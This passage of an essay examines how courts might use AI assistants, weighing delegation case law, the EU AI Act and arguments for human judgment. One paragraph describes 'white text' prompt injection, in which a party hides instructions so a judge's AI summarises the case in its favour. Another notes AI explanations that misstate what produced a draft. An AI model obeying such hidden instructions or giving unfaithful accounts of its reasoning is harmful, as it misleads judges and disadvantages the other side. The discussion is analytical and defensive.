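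Under *Raddatz*, the judge may start from a recommended result but must decide the contested points anew. The benefits judge may therefore start from the six-page draft, but is wrong not to check it against the evidence. The procedure for magistrates has a remedy for this that the benefits court lacks. The parties receive the magistrate's recommendation and have 14 days to object, and the judge must then reconsider whatever they dispute. A court could treat an AI draft the same way by sending it to both sides, inviting objections and requiring the judge to decide the disputed points from the evidence. An applicant who saw that the software had confused two hospital visits could then tell the judge before the ruling rather than on appeal.

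This would be slower than signing drafts, but much faster than writing every ruling from scratch. It would fail people who can't tell what is wrong with a draft or don't reply in time. In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court said that the magistrates statute does not require a judge to review findings that nobody objects to. That is tolerable when a magistrate has heard the parties. If software wrote the recommendation and the applicant was too ill to respond, no human would have considered the case.

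Britain's *Carltona* principle is the most permissive of the four. During the Second World War, officials requisitioned a food company's factory under a power the law gave to the Commissioners of Works. An assistant secretary had signed the notice, and the company argued that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), Lord Greene replied that no minister could personally attend to everything in a department. An official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it, and for choosing an official too junior for the job.

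If *Carltona* applied to the benefits court, the six-page draft might count as the judge's decision even if she had never read it. But the principle depends on a responsible official doing the thinking, and software is not an official. It also depends on Parliament being able to question the minister, whereas judges are held accountable through published reasons and appeals. Those safeguards work less well when the reasons came from an assistant nobody can question. The principle has limits even for ministers. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention because a junior minister had made the detention order, which the law required the Secretary of State to consider personally.

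### How far an AI resembles a clerk

The law of delegation therefore gives judges wide discretion to use assistants. But that law developed for human assistants, and judges might not control software in the ways they control clerks.

An American judge typically chooses her own clerks after reading their work and interviewing them. Few judges will have as much freedom to choose their AI. Judges in England and Wales may use only approved tools, and a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI assesses each new product, as Scottish Legal News reports. That is arguably better than leaving each judge to evaluate software alone. But the Ministry of Justice, an executive department, will run the pilot that gives Crown Court judges AI for analysing case material, researching the law and identifying cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants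 in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The state prosecutes most of the cases in that court. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, argues that judges should have their own secure environment for testing the most capable models. Court-run testing would make choosing an AI more like choosing a clerk, though a company would still have trained the model and may have some influence through it.

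The judge also watches a clerk learn the job. Over a year, the judge learns that one clerk writes beautifully but misses deadlines, while another is sound on procedure but trusts expert witnesses too much. A judge can learn an AI's habits in the same way, but has to start again if the vendor replaces the model. Courts could reduce this problem by keeping the same version and retesting before any change.

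A judge can ask a clerk why a memo recommends one side, and a good clerk will remember the document that settled it. AI will also answer such a question, usually fluently, but its answer may not describe what actually produced the draft. Rodriguez encountered this problem when he asked Merlin to draft a ruling on a free-speech claim after publishing his own. Merlin applied the strictest constitutional test, as he had, but he suspected it did so simply because the plaintiffs, who favoured that test, had filed more briefs than the defendants. A judge who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing wrong. The rest of the draft was poor, with only two or three of its 12 pages relevant. It came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and a current model would do far better. But better drafts would make it harder to notice when a right answer was reached for a bad reason.

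Clerks get their reasons wrong too. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, points out that a clerk who writes a memo has already chosen the issues, the chronology and the authorities before the judge reads it. In *Invisible Judgments*, she calls these choices "micro-judgments" and admits that she could not list all the ones behind any of her own rulings. Current AI tools make such choices in seconds and hide them in a polished answer, which she considers far more dangerous than invented cases. She would like tools that ask the judge to frame the issue before they offer anything, then set the judge's version beside those of the parties. They would also record the judge's first inclination and show it again at the end. This seems a better use of AI than drafting if the aim is to keep the decision with the judge, although Dominguez Braswell warns that a badly designed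 checkpoint might reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it.

Outsiders can influence a judge's AI in a way that wouldn't work on her clerk. The English guidance describes "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document by making the letters the same colour as the page. A clerk would read past them, but the software might follow them and summarise the case in that party's favour, without the judge or the other side knowing about the instructions.

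A judge can also dismiss a careless clerk, and most clerks work hard to avoid that because their careers depend on the judge's good opinion. A judge can stop using an AI system, but the system has no career to lose. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas made a related point in 2023 when he required lawyers to certify that someone had checked any AI-drafted text in their filings. As Browning recounts, Starr observed that lawyers swear an oath to uphold the law and set aside their prejudices, while the people who program AI do not. Defenders of the analogy can accept this and conclude that a judge should check software more closely than a trusted clerk. That is a fair reply, but the extra checking reduces the time saved.

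The comparison with clerks fails most clearly because a clerk serves one judge, while a single AI system may serve thousands. Suppose 1,000 judges each have a clerk, and every clerk has an independent 2% chance of misreading a new rule on disability benefits. About 20 judges get a wrong draft and about 980 get a right one. The resulting rulings conflict, and an appeal court can notice the conflict. If all the judges instead use one assistant that reads the rule the same way every time and has the same 2% chance of misreading it, the expected number of wrong drafts is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that none are wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are. If all are wrong, the courts agree, so no conflict reveals the error, and the appeal judges may be using the same assistant.

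A court can test a shared AI tool on hundreds of old cases before any judge relies on it, which nobody can do with a clerk, and can correct a fault everywhere once someone finds it. Similar cases are also more likely to get similar treatment. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, describe courts in Brazil building their own generative systems under central leadership, and China developing a national AI model for its judiciary alongside software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. American courts are more fragmented and have fewer purpose-built systems, which makes quality uneven but also makes a single nationwide error less likely. A country that wants one system for all its courts could keep some of that protection by having a different model, or a person working without AI, check a random sample of the drafts.

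### Treating AI like an agency

A powerful AI system may resemble an executive agency more than a clerk. Congress delegates work to agencies because they know more than it does, but that also makes it hard for Congress to tell whether they are pursuing their own aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, sees the same two features in advanced AI and looks to administrative law for ways to manage them. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, for example to propose the level of risk at which a company must run more thorough safety tests, but much of it also applies to courts.

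Under American law, Congress is supposed to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to be especially clear when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that delegations to AI should likewise be limited in scope, with some matters kept for humans. In the benefits court, the judges might let the software list the medical reports and flag contradictions between them, but not assess whether the applicant was honest about her pain. An instruction to "prepare the case" would be too vague to limit what the software does.

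Administrative law also compensates for a reviewer's lack of expertise by regulating how an agency decides. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a pollutant is right can still check that the agency considered the whole record, let affected people comment and gave its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards. Caputo would ask the same of AI, and hopes that inspecting a model's internal workings and written reasoning could eventually reveal more about its motives than anyone can learn about an agency's. An accountable human might still make the final decision.

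This is more demanding than the clerk analogy and more useful, because the judge can use it to decide what to check when checking everything is impossible. But while a separate court reviews an agency's decision, the judge who reviews the AI's work is the same person who wanted to save time by using it. To close that gap, someone else in the court system would have to examine, at least occasionally, how the drafts were produced.

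### When a signature isn't enough

People can be responsible for things they didn't decide. An employer may have to pay when a delivery driver hits a parked car, even though the employer wasn't driving. Similarly, when a judge accepts responsibility for a decision, the applicant knows whom to blame but not necessarily who made it. Two courts outside the United States have looked beyond who was formally responsible, and they reached opposite conclusions.

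In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. With some exceptions, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. If only the bank's formal decision counted, companies could avoid the law by splitting the process in two, and the borrower would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that didn't have one.

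If the *SCHUFA* reasoning applied to judging, the six-page draft would be the real decision whenever judges drew strongly on such drafts, even if a judge signed the ruling. This is an analogy, since the ruling concerned credit scores and the GDPR allows exceptions that a legislature could use for courts. It also leaves open how much reliance is too much. A high rate of agreement with the drafts would prove little, as with the humanities endowment's advisers, so a court could learn more by withholding the draft in a random 5% of cases. If judges overturned 15% of refusals without a draft and 4% with one, the drafts would clearly be changing results, but the court would still have to find out whether judges decided more cases correctly with the drafts or without them.

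In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter from the tax office was a legal decision. A tax officer had entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter telling Pintarich that the office would accept about A$839,000 as a lump sum including interest. He paid it. The tax office then said that the letter was a mistake, that nobody had decided to waive the remaining interest, and that he still owed it. Two of the three judges agreed, because a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly, and nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to technology that can decide without human thought.

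If the same requirement applied to rulings, one that a judge signed without reading might not count as a decision. That could protect applicants, but it could also be used against them. In *Pintarich* the government used the requirement to get out of a letter that a citizen had relied on, and an agency that lost in the benefits court could try the same argument against an applicant who had won. The danger is limited because a court's judgment normally stands until another court sets it aside. The requirement is also easy to meet, because a judge who reads six pages and thinks "that seems right" has gone through a mental process of some kind. And if American courts adopted it for judges, the 1941 *Morgan* ruling would usually keep anyone from finding out what that process was.

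*SCHUFA* offers the more practical test, because a court can measure how strongly its judges rely on drafts across many cases without asking them what they were thinking. Defenders of AI help have good reason to accept this test, because if a judge's responsibility makes the help legitimate, they should want evidence that the judge is doing more than passing the draft on.

### The European Union's rules for judicial AI

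The EU's AI Act puts the idea of a responsible human into law. It classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. That class excludes tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, and can exclude some tools that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble guides how courts interpret the Act but doesn't itself create duties.

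Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Users must be able to ignore or override the output, and the supplier must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

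In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think the Act may be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it gives the duty to address that bias to the right party. Only the supplier has a duty to enable awareness of over-reliance, although over-reliance happens where people use the system and its causes include motivation and working conditions as well as design. A software company can put a warning on every draft, but it can't reduce a judge's load of 3,000 cases. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a machine often requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, and nobody knows that in a close case on which reasonable judges differ.

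These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The rules for AI that helps judges decide cases will now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, the binding limits on how European judges use such tools come mainly from national law and the GDPR.

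## The case that the judgment itself must be human

Some philosophers and lawyers think part of judging should stay with people even if a machine could do it more accurately. Most limits on judicial AI respond instead to its faults. It can invent cases, overlook a crucial document, or give reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. Better software would weaken all the objections based on these faults.

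Suppose the benefits court checks its software and its own judges against a panel of senior judges, and finds that the software gets 4 cases in 100 wrong while the judges get 10 wrong. Keeping the decision with the judges would then mean 60 more wrong results for every 1,000 applicants. Those who hold that the judgment itself must be human would still keep it with the judges, so they need a reason strong enough to justify those errors.

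### The right to be heard

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) gave one such reason, though he didn't have AI in mind. He distinguished courts from other bodies that make impartial rulings because the people affected are guaranteed a chance to present evidence and reasoned argument. A judge at a livestock fair should also be impartial, but doesn't have to let farmers argue about their cattle. A court's judge has a duty to pay attention, and so does wrong by sleeping through a lawyer's argument. Elections offer no such guarantee of a hearing, since a voter who falls asleep during a campaign broadcast has done nothing very wrong.

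Fuller thought that a court's decision must be rationally defensible, because the parties can take part in the decision only through argument. If the court made no attempt to defend its decision rationally, the hearing would have been a farce.

The conclusion that a judge must be human also depends on the premise that software can't attend to an argument. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, relies on something close to this premise. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, the court tells litigants that it does not currently use AI to decide cases or prepare reasons, because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process".

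That premise looks weak. Current models can follow a long argument, find a gap in it, and change their answer when someone adds a good point. Perhaps this only resembles reasoning, but Fuller cared about whether arguments influence decisions. A court can test that by adding a strong argument to an old file and checking whether the software's answer changes when it should. Software might well pass this test more often than tired judges do.

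Fuller's idea of a duty gives the argument a better foundation. People can blame the sleeping judge because she owed the parties her attention. Software that skips a page has malfunctioned, but it had no duty to anyone. The officials who bought it may owe the public a reliable system, but none of them owes an individual applicant a hearing. On this version of the argument, an applicant whose case goes to software loses a decision-maker who owes her attention, even if the software responds to every point she makes.

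The argument rules out step five on the scale, where the AI's decision takes effect by itself. It also rules out step four, where the AI recommends a result, if the judge approves the recommendation without considering what the parties said. It allows step three, where AI writes up the decision, if the judge has heard the case and chosen the result. Summaries at step two carry a less obvious risk, because they can leave out something a party said. Suppose an applicant writes that the agency has confused her earnings with her sister's, and the software omits her letter from its summary because it seems to repeat her application form. A judge who reads only the summary, however attentively, hasn't heard her objection.

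Fuller's argument allows software elsewhere in the court, because he thought some tasks were unsuited to adjudication. He called them "polycentric", meaning that each choice affects all the others. When two museums must divide a collection of paintings, for example, the one that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less. A court calendar is also polycentric, since moving one case forward pushes others back. Software could arrange the calendar without depriving anyone of a hearing, as long as every case eventually reaches a judge.

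### Judgment by someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, under the same law and procedures. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day stand trial for theft. This "role-reversibility" makes the juror think "there but for the grace of god", and it makes the verdict an act of self-rule. On their account, software can't judge in this way, however accurate it is, because it can't stand trial.

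In a follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call this a "deontic" reason, one based on duty rather than consequences, which would hold even if machines became superior by every utilitarian measure. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could tell software to cut sentences by a third whenever a defendant shows remorse, but that would arguably be one more sentencing rule, whereas mercy is usually understood as a choice by someone who was free to be harsh.

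In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a democracy with AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. For example, if people worry that a judge with nothing to fear from the law will be cruel, legislators could test the software for cruelty and order changes. AI judges might therefore not need to be subject to the law they apply, though human judges still would.

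Another difficulty is that judges in real courts may never be subject to the kinds of decisions they review. A federal judge with a salary for life is unlikely to need disability benefits, and the government can't remove an American citizen under the Alien Enemies Act. Yet it would be strange to say that Judge Boasberg was unfit to hear the deportation case because he could never have been on one of the planes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is much more convincing for the criminal jury, which is their main example. Mercy also matters less when a court reviews an agency, because an applicant who meets the conditions for a benefit is already entitled to it.

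So role-reversibility is a strong objection to automated criminal verdicts, but a weaker one to automated review of the executive. It is compatible with AI recommendations if a person really makes the decision, and it gives no reason to avoid AI for searching, summarising or drafting. Mercy may be a reason for more caution at step four, because a judge who sees "four years" on a screen before she meets the defendant might come to think of leniency as a departure she has to justify.

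### Being owed an answer

The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas is less absolute. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), he thinks people who ask whether AI could replace judges focus too much on outputs, such as whether the decisions follow the law. He thinks they neglect the process, including whether anyone can explain a decision and answer for it, and whether there is reciprocity between those who judge and those they judge.

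Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves and prescribes without discussing the illness. The other treats free citizens, learns from them and their families, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but only the second acts as though he owes the patient an explanation.

A person who loses in court may want someone to answer for the decision. If a judge gives little weight to a letter from the applicant's family doctor, the applicant can demand to know why on appeal, and other people can criticise the judge by name. If software decides the case, it can produce an explanation on request, but no person reached the conclusion being explained. The company that built the software can explain how it trained the model, but probably not why the applicant lost.

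Tasioulas accepts that these considerations do not settle the case against AI judges. That seems right, and it means he need not claim that no gain in accuracy could ever justify using one. The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and rejects any general right to a human decision. For a parking fine, most people would probably take the more accurate decision. Before a court took away their child, they would want a person to face them and explain. The benefits court falls in between, and 60 extra mistakes per 1,000 applicants are a lot to accept in exchange for an explanation from a human.

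A court could let software decide first and give anyone who loses a fresh hearing before a judge. But many people who are ill or confused by the process would never ask for one. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would also rule out this arrangement for generative AI, because they guarantee effective access to a human judge and state that the AI's output is never binding.

A judge can use drafts and recommendations and still be answerable for the result, as long as she can defend it herself. One way to test this would be to ask her a question the draft doesn't cover. If she can only repeat what the draft says, she is delivering somebody else's decision.

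### A slow change in what courts value

Even if each use of AI were acceptable on its own, many years of use might change a legal system for the worse. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) contrasts two ideals of judging. In "equitable justice", a judge uses moral discretion to fit the decision to the person, while "codified justice" puts standardisation above discretion. Most legal systems need some of each, and codified justice is much older than AI. Two of the article's examples, according to the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, are the federal sentencing guidelines and the matrices officials use to award disability benefits.

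Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI to shift the balance from human discretion toward standardised decisions through a feedback loop. Standardised decisions are the easiest to automate, so courts automate them first. Firms that sell the software advertise its speed and consistency, and human discretion begins to look slow and erratic. Legislators then have a reason to rewrite the law so that software can apply it. Murder, for example, can require a "malignant heart", a moral idea that is very hard to measure. If software handled the rest of a murder case well, lawmakers might replace that requirement with something it could measure, without anyone having to decide that moral judgment mattered less.

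Jotwell's reviewer sees the same risk in football. Video review generally settles whether a goal was scored, but it only advises the referee on penalties and sendings-off, where referees have traditionally considered fairness as well as the rules. Even this advice may push them towards the technically correct decision.

Unlike the other arguments, this worry extends even to AI drafts. If thousands of judges each choose their own results but let the same model write the reasons, the law may still become more uniform. However, Re and Solow-Niederman are making a prediction, which is a reason for caution but not for banning any particular use. They also see benefits in codified justice, which can reduce bias and treat similar people alike. A benefits court that already works from matrices has less discretion to lose than a criminal court.

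Part of their argument has weakened since 2019. They worried that AI would ignore whatever doesn't show up in data, such as sincerity or remorse. A current language model can read a letter of apology and discuss whether it sounds sincere. But one model will tend to judge every such letter by the same standards. If a court keeps the same version for years, those standards also stay fixed, whereas human judges retire and their successors bring new views.

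### Where courts draw the line

Courts that reserve judging for humans often do so both on principle and because they doubt today's software. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, found a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present".

Quebec's courts make a more permanent claim. On 4 September 2026, the province's four chief judges announced joint guidelines and said that generative AI could not do the work of judging, even in part ("même en partie"), according to the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). Two incidents that year had made the subject urgent. In March, La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, which raised the suspicion that AI had helped write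 it, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). In April, Justice Martin Sheehan set aside an arbitrator's award that relied on invented references, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026).

Sheehan's objections went beyond invented references. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the court also considered AI's rigid programmed logic inconsistent with the exercise of discretion. That description fits older rule-based software better than a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

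The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* bans judges from delegating decisions to AI, however sophisticated it becomes. Better technology could remove some of the reasons it gives, such as that judges have no approved, secure AI tool and that nobody can see clearly how the existing ones work. Other reasons would remain, including that judging involves moral responsibility and respect for people's dignity.

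The guidelines are formally recommendations, but they rule out AI entirely for the tasks they reserve to judges, such as assessing credibility and drafting reasons. Judges may use it to search documents, build a chronology from facts they have already identified, and produce a purely descriptive summary of testimony. They may also use it to polish or translate their own writing, except for draft judgments, so a judge could get help with a speech but not with the grammar of a ruling. On the five-step scale, the guidelines allow limited use at steps one and two and none above that.

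AI may report what a witness said and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. This aim is sensible but hard to achieve, because a two-page summary of 200 pages of testimony leaves out nearly everything, and choosing what to keep means judging what is relevant. Dominguez Braswell calls choices like these "micro-judgments". As a safeguard, Quebec's guidelines have judges check the summary against their notes, the recording or the transcript, but they concede that this may cancel out the time saved.

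New South Wales bars judges from using generative AI to assess evidence, write reasons or even proofread a judgment. The Victorian Law Reform Commission would ban AI decision-making but allow supportive uses. It also quotes Canadian guidance under which no judge may delegate decision-making authority, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program". Clerks may not decide cases, but many help write rulings, so a ban on delegating decisions doesn't automatically ban AI drafts. Courts that want to forbid drafts need a further reason, such as anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgment. Quebec's courts recognise this risk, and the optional checklist attached to their guidelines includes whether the judge worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it.

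### Hurried judges and hidden drafts

People who would give AI a larger role point out that human judges are often hurried or biased, and that much human review is cursory. A defender of human judgment can answer that the remedy for a judge who falls asleep is to wake her, since she still has a duty to listen and the applicant can complain that she broke it.

That answer is convincing only if the judges have time to listen. Without AI, the twenty judges in the earlier example could fully review only half of 1,000 cases a month. If such a court refuses all help, it must double the number of judges, halve the time for each case, or leave half the applicants without a hearing. Defenders of human judgment have good reason to accept AI at steps one and two, with careful checking, because it may let more people reach a judge.

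Bias is harder to deal with, since a judge who tends to believe well-dressed witnesses may never notice that she does. A court could use AI to analyze her past rulings and show her such a pattern before she hears the next case. None of the arguments for human judgment gives a reason to refuse this help, since the judge would still decide the case.

Some people would keep human judges for difficult cases and let AI decide simple ones. In a 2024 speech, the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos said that using AI for "broadly mechanical decisions", such as the amount of a pension or benefit, would probably save time and money, but he called for discussion of whether it would violate human rights. One objection, made in an essay in Stuff, is that someone has to decide which cases are simple, and that the result would be two tiers of justice, with human judges for only some people. The case of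 the two sisters' earnings shows how hard it can be to identify a simple case, because it seems to need only arithmetic until someone reads the letter.

A rule against AI drafting is also difficult to enforce. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that by 2024 several of its judges were already using AI personally, with no oversight from the court. The court responded with a controlled trial. Millán's *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (2025) reported that about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for making decisions. Ten months later, the joint guidelines advised every judge in the province against drafting reasons with AI. The court cannot easily tell whether judges who found it useful have stopped. Invented citations sometimes reveal that a judge used AI, but better models produce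 fewer of them.

A clear ban on AI drafts can do some good even if courts can't enforce it. Nobody can check whether a judge kept an open mind until the end of a trial, yet most judges take that duty seriously, and most would probably respect the ban too. The others might use AI secretly, with no approved software and no colleague to warn them about its mistakes. A court couldn't stop a judge from pasting a file into a chatbot at home, but it could reduce the temptation by giving judges a secure tool that searches and summarises, records every request, and does not draft reasons.

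## The case that the quality of a decision matters more than its author

If a court wrongly upholds the refusal of a disability benefit, the applicant can't pay her rent, whether a judge or a machine made the mistake. People who put quality first think others overlook her when they debate human judgment. In the earlier comparison, keeping the judges meant 60 more wrong results for every 1,000 applicants.

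Quality includes consistency and justification as well as accuracy. Two applicants with the same injury and work history shouldn't get different results because they drew different judges, and each should get written reasons that she can check and challenge. On this view, a decision that is accurate, consistent and well justified gives people good grounds to accept it, and a human author adds little. This claim about normative legitimacy is fairly plausible, since Fallon counts the justice of results among the sources of such legitimacy. The view also permits fully automated decisions, step five on the scale.

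### Volokh's blind test

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh made a bold version of this argument in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), before software could write a passable brief. He proposed judging an AI by its output and ignoring how it works inside. He named his test after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts grades the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human judge. It doesn't have to be perfect, because the judges it would replace aren't perfect either. To qualify for the Supreme Court, a program would have to match the experienced appeal judges who usually get that job.

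The panel judges opinions by how persuasive it finds them. Volokh chose this test because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer to a legal question, so there is no agreed set of answers to grade against. If a benefit rule excludes anyone who "works", and an applicant looks after her grandchild three days a week, the software would write the best opinion it could for her and the best it could for the agency, estimate which was more persuasive, and issue that one. For disputes about facts, he would test the software on old cases in which conclusive evidence turned up later, and count how often it found the truth.

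He expects courts to make this change gradually. The software would start as an assistant that drafts opinions. If judges almost never had to change its drafts, and it passed the blind test, the court could promote it and stop reviewing every draft, much as a law firm does when it makes an associate a partner. Businesses could try it first in private arbitration, where both sides can agree to use it.

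Volokh answers the objection that software can't be wise or compassionate by arguing that the panel can grade opinions for compassion too. If the software wins, he says, litigants will get more compassionate rulings than they get now. He also accepts that an AI's explanation may not describe what produced its result, but thinks human judges are often in the same position, since few of them can say exactly why they believed one witness over another.

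In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects that reply. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that even a perfect prediction of what a good judge would decide lacks the rationale that a valid decision needs, because the prediction comes from correlations in legal texts. A sound written argument, whatever its source, may be enough for an applicant who wants to appeal. The court has more reason to care about what produced the decision. If software reaches the right result because one side filed more briefs, as Judge Rodriguez suspected of Merlin, it will reach the wrong one when the side with the weaker case files more.

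Persuasiveness is also a limited measure, because an opinion that leaves out the applicant's letter about her sister's earnings may persuade everyone who hasn't read the file. Volokh would choose retired judges as evaluators because they have spent decades resisting manipulation by lawyers, but that experience helps them resist rhetoric more than it helps them notice missing facts. They would need to read the whole file, which makes the test slower and more expensive, though a court would need to run it only once for each version of the software.

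The test also depends on people who can recognise good legal work, and most of them learned how by practising law or judging. Volokh notes that if AI replaced lawyers and judges, there might eventually be no retired ones left to serve on the panel. He hopes that scholars and activists would still know enough.

He thinks the most serious practical problems are hacking and litigants who exploit glitches. These problems would be worse in a court that reviews the government. A benefits applicant appears once, but the agency files thousands of cases a year and could work out which phrases tend to win.

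A more basic objection is that courts do more than produce rulings. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* questions the common assumption that outcomes and their justifications are the only outputs that matter when software replaces a judge. A judge who notices the same database error in ten files can ask the agency's lawyer about it in open court, where a reporter may be listening. If a program decided all ten cases correctly, the agency might never have to explain the error. That loss matters much more when the court is supposed to be a check than in a private dispute over a fence.

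### A right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asked what could justify a legal right to have a person decide. He considered accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the worry that machines don't reason or treat people as individuals, and wider effects on society. He reached the narrower conclusion that none of these supports a general right.

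Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that we should look at errors across the whole system, even though her case seems to show that everyone should be able to appeal to a human. Human reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and the people who appeal are not always those harmed by the machine's errors, since whether someone complains may depend more on wealth and education.

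Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 40 wrong. A hundred people appeal their refusals, 15 of which were wrong. The reviewers correct 12 of those 15 errors but wrongly grant 20 of the other 85 claims, so total errors rise from 40 to 48. If the reviewers had wrongly granted only 5 claims, the total would have fallen to 33, so the argument depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are.

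It also treats all errors alike. In the first version of the example, appeals give 12 eligible people the money they need, but they also give money to 20 people who don't qualify. A legislature could reasonably prefer that to the original 40 errors. Huq answers that the money may have been meant for someone needier, which is true if the budget is fixed.

Huq would give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, and this right would also protect due process, privacy and equality. He later explained in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* that people would be entitled to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument, but not to a correct decision in every case. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes the underlying idea to be that people should get the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a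 machine.

In the narrow statistical sense, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the defendants it gives a 10% chance of missing their court date, about 10% should miss it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the tools that criminal courts use to predict such outcomes and finds that very few studies report calibration at all. Most of the tools use old statistical methods, not modern AI. One review of six pretrial tools found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparisons with human judges gave mixed results. Governments that already use such tools would therefore struggle to show that they respect the right Huq proposes.

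Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 20% of defendants miss their court dates, a tool that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between defendants. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a rare illness, and 30 of the software's 40 errors fall on them. The software is wrong about 60% of the people with that illness and about 1% of everyone else. A court that looked only at the total would prefer it to judges who get 10% of both groups wrong. The people with the illness would have good reason to object, which is why Huq's addition of equality matters.

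Solove and Matsumi (2024) doubt that the flaws of human judges make a good argument for machines. They think automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable information, which changes the decision itself. A program meant to assess how disabled a person is might instead measure how many appointments she attended. This objection, like a related one from Re and Solow-Niederman, has less force against language models, although someone still has to choose which results to measure when testing them.

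Huq's conclusion doesn't extend to most of what courts do when they check an executive. He excludes decisions that involve moral judgment and many questions that now go to trial. On his account, a machine might decide who qualifies for a benefit, but not whether a minister acted unreasonably in cutting it. Volokh would let software decide both if it passed the test.

### Following the law more strictly than judges do

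In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal, from an international war crimes case, had four versions, which differed in whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges but failed. With 31 judges spread over four versions, only about eight would have read each one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how judges in general behave.

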